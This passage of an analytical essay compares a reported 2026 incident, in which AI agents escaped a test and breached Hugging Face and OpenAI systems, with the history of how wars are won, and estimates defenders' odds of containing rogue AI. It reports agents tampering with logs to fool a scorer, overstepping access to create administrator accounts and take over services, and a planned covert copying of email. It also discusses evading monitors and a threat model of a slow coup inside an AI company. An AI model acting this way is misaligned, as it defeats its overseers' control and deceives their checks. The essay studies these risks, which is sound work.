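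Sullivan distinguishes aims that force alone can achieve from aims that require consent. This distinction is more encouraging for the defenders, because deleting a rogue system doesn't require its cooperation. But they have to find every copy, which is difficult. If defenders have a 99% chance of finding each of 100 copies, and these chances are independent, they find all of them only 37% of the time. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the responsible family of models by 23 July, then found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July. It had missed that version even though the version was not hiding and OpenAI owned the machines.

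The Taliban's survival mattered because they could recruit, rearm and come back. A rogue AI that survives as a few copies on stolen machines has achieved little if it can't get more machines, so its survival is not necessarily a disaster.

Humans also might not be the less determined side. People who thought a rogue system might kill them would presumably accept large losses to stop it, but it may look like a minor nuisance at first. In June, OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the test, and in early July the company resumed testing within days of finding that agents had taken over one of its internal services. It became much more willing to make sacrifices only after the attack on Hugging Face, when it delayed training its most advanced models at what it calls significant cost.

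Selection effects probably carry over too. Weak states tend to fight when they have some hidden advantage, and a capable AI with long-term aims would likewise try to act when it expected to succeed. Defenders' results against clumsy systems would then be a poor guide to how they would do against patient ones, especially if some of the patient ones are never discovered. Here is an invented example with 100 rogue systems:

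| | Number | Contained | Known failures | Undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy systems | 90 | 89 | 1 | 0 |
| Patient systems | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| All systems | 100 | 95 | 1 | 4 |

Defenders would see 96 cases and count 95 successes, or 99%. The true rate is 95%, and against patient systems it is 60%.

The July agents were among the clumsy ones. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the longer report, writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did tamper with records of their own actions, but to fool the automated scorer. They also flooded a company's internal service with so much traffic that it broke down, which an agent that cared about escaping human notice would not have done.

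But a rogue system could also misjudge its chances, as many states that started wars after 1945 seem to have done. The July agents, for example, spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Waiting is also risky, because a developer may replace a model within months and defenders can use the time to improve their security. A system might therefore act before it is ready, which would weaken the selection effect.

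### What has no counterpart in war

The defenders' greatest advantage is that AI runs on hardware that somebody can switch off, a weakness human armies do not share. A large share of the agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity on the message board then dropped sharply. The researchers do not know why the runs ended.

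A rogue system also lacks most of what kept weak movements alive. It has no villages to feed it and no territory, and it may have no sponsor. But it could find sanctuary on machines whose owners don't notice it, much as the Taliban found sanctuary in Pakistan, and a hostile government or criminal group might shelter it for reasons of its own.

On the other side, a trained AI model needs only spare hardware to copy itself, while a state needs about eighteen years to raise a new soldier. AI agents can also use what earlier ones achieved. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's services. The next day, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

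An AI might also be far more skilled than its opponents. Biddle's theory suggests that material superiority would then count for less. But past wars don't show how many times more resources the AI's opponents would need, because no army has faced an enemy that planned better than any human staff.

The defenders would have AI systems of their own, so the gap in skill might be small. Hugging Face first detected the intrusion with the help of AI. The investigators from METR and Redwood also relied heavily on AI agents, because three people could not read more than a thousand long transcripts in six days. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing services and describe the agents as often unreliable. For this analysis they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack (Greenblatt attributes about 5% of the activity to it). There is no sign that it tried to protect the attackers,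 but defenders who depend on AI need good reasons to trust it.

The most important difference from war may be that a rogue system can run on the defenders' own machines. The closest human parallel is a coup, in which a few officers take over a state with its own soldiers. Capability indices can't predict coups, because the plotters' weapons count as the government's until they use them. Some researchers worry about a slow coup, in which agents hide inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models, while the staff keep supplying them with chips.

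Coup-proofing weakens armies and, if the parallel holds, preventing an AI takeover has a similar drawback. Developers can limit what their AI systems may do and whom they may communicate with, but those limits make the systems less useful, including for defence.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that the agents came back after the attack on Hugging Face and "took control of a large part of OpenAI as well". OpenAI describes a more limited breach, in which the agents gained full administrator access to one research cluster but did not affect the company's products or its customers' data. Even by OpenAI's account, the agents briefly had the highest level of access to some of the machines that were supposed to contain them.

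### Winning every time

A resource advantage guarantees safety only if the defenders win every contest that could end in disaster. If contests are independent and a side has a 99% chance of winning each one, its chance of winning all 50 is 61% (0.99⁵⁰). The table shows the chance of never losing for other success rates and numbers of contests.

| Chance of winning each contest | 10 contests | 50 contests | 500 contests |
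|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

To be 99% sure of winning all 50, a side needs a 99.98% chance of winning each. None of the measures tested on wars came close to that. The best one predicted the winner in 78% of Beckley's one-on-one wars, though the advantage in most of those wars was presumably much smaller than 99 to 1.

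Nobody knows how many contests there will be. California says in its suit that OpenAI has admitted to at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that AI companies and outside researchers are looking into tens of thousands of episodes. A side that wins 99% of the time has a 45% chance of winning 80 contests in a row and practically no chance of winning 10,000 in a row.

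But very few of these episodes can have risked disaster. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. If a count includes episodes like this one, the defenders' chance of avoiding disaster in each must be far above 99%. It would be misleading to apply a success rate for serious contests to a total of mostly minor ones.

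The calculation also assumes that the contests are independent, which they probably won't be. Many companies use the same software and similar safeguards, so they may share weaknesses. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all defenders share a flaw that would make them lose 20% of their contests, and that they otherwise never lose. They still win 99% of contests on average, but their chance of winning all 50 is now 95% instead of 61%. If the flaw exists, however, they should expect to lose about ten contests.

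The odds may also change from one contest to the next. If the defenders start with a 1% chance of losing and learn enough each time to cut it by a tenth, their chance of never losing is about 90%, even if the contests go on forever. If rogue systems improve faster and the chance of a loss instead rises by a twentieth each time, the defenders have only about a 12% chance of winning all 50. Which side is improving faster is therefore more informative than the average success rate so far.

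Finally, defenders can recover from some losses. If they can recover from nine in ten, a 1% chance of losing each contest becomes a 0.1% chance of losing permanently, and the chance of avoiding a permanent loss in 50 contests rises from 61% to 95%. A rogue AI breached Hugging Face in July, and the company then fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that a similar breach at a bank or hospital might have worse consequences, but institutions can usually recover from those too.

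States have recovered from terrible defeats when they kept the means to rebuild, as the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. By analogy, a defeat by a rogue AI would be permanent if it killed vast numbers of people or took away what they needed to fight back, such as control over the chips or the systems that monitor them. The saying that defenders must succeed every time while an attacker needs to succeed only once is true only of permanent defeats.

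### Evidence from one contained incident

Containing one rogue AI incident is weak evidence of how often defenders would contain others. Defenders who could contain only 5% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of containing the first. Suppose the true rate is either 99% or 70%, and both seem equally likely at first. One contained incident raises the probability of the 99% rate from 50% to only 59%.

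People who think defenders have the advantage can point out that the agents never gained a lasting foothold outside OpenAI, as far as anyone knows, and that two companies stopped them with ordinary measures such as revoking access and switching off machines. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents were also over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models. In July, OpenAI had left many safeguards off to measure what the models could do.

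People who doubt that advantage can reply that it did not prevent the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI suspected that its own agents were responsible. Part of the drop in activity may have been luck, since nobody has shown that a defender caused it. The agents were trying to get a high test score, so the incident is poor evidence of how well OpenAI could stop a system that was trying to survive.

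A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to the Hindustan Times. The evidence is mixed by that definition, because OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for almost two weeks in July but could stop them fairly quickly once it knew what they were doing.

Some critics reject the story of AI going rogue altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, warns that self-serving hype is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

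Khlaaf is probably right that OpenAI could have prevented this attack, since it had many warnings and its monitors were not running. If so, the incident does not show that skilful AI can overcome a large material disadvantage, because OpenAI made so little use of its advantage. But a developer with the equivalent of more than a million advanced chips failed to take precautions that it had ample resources to take.
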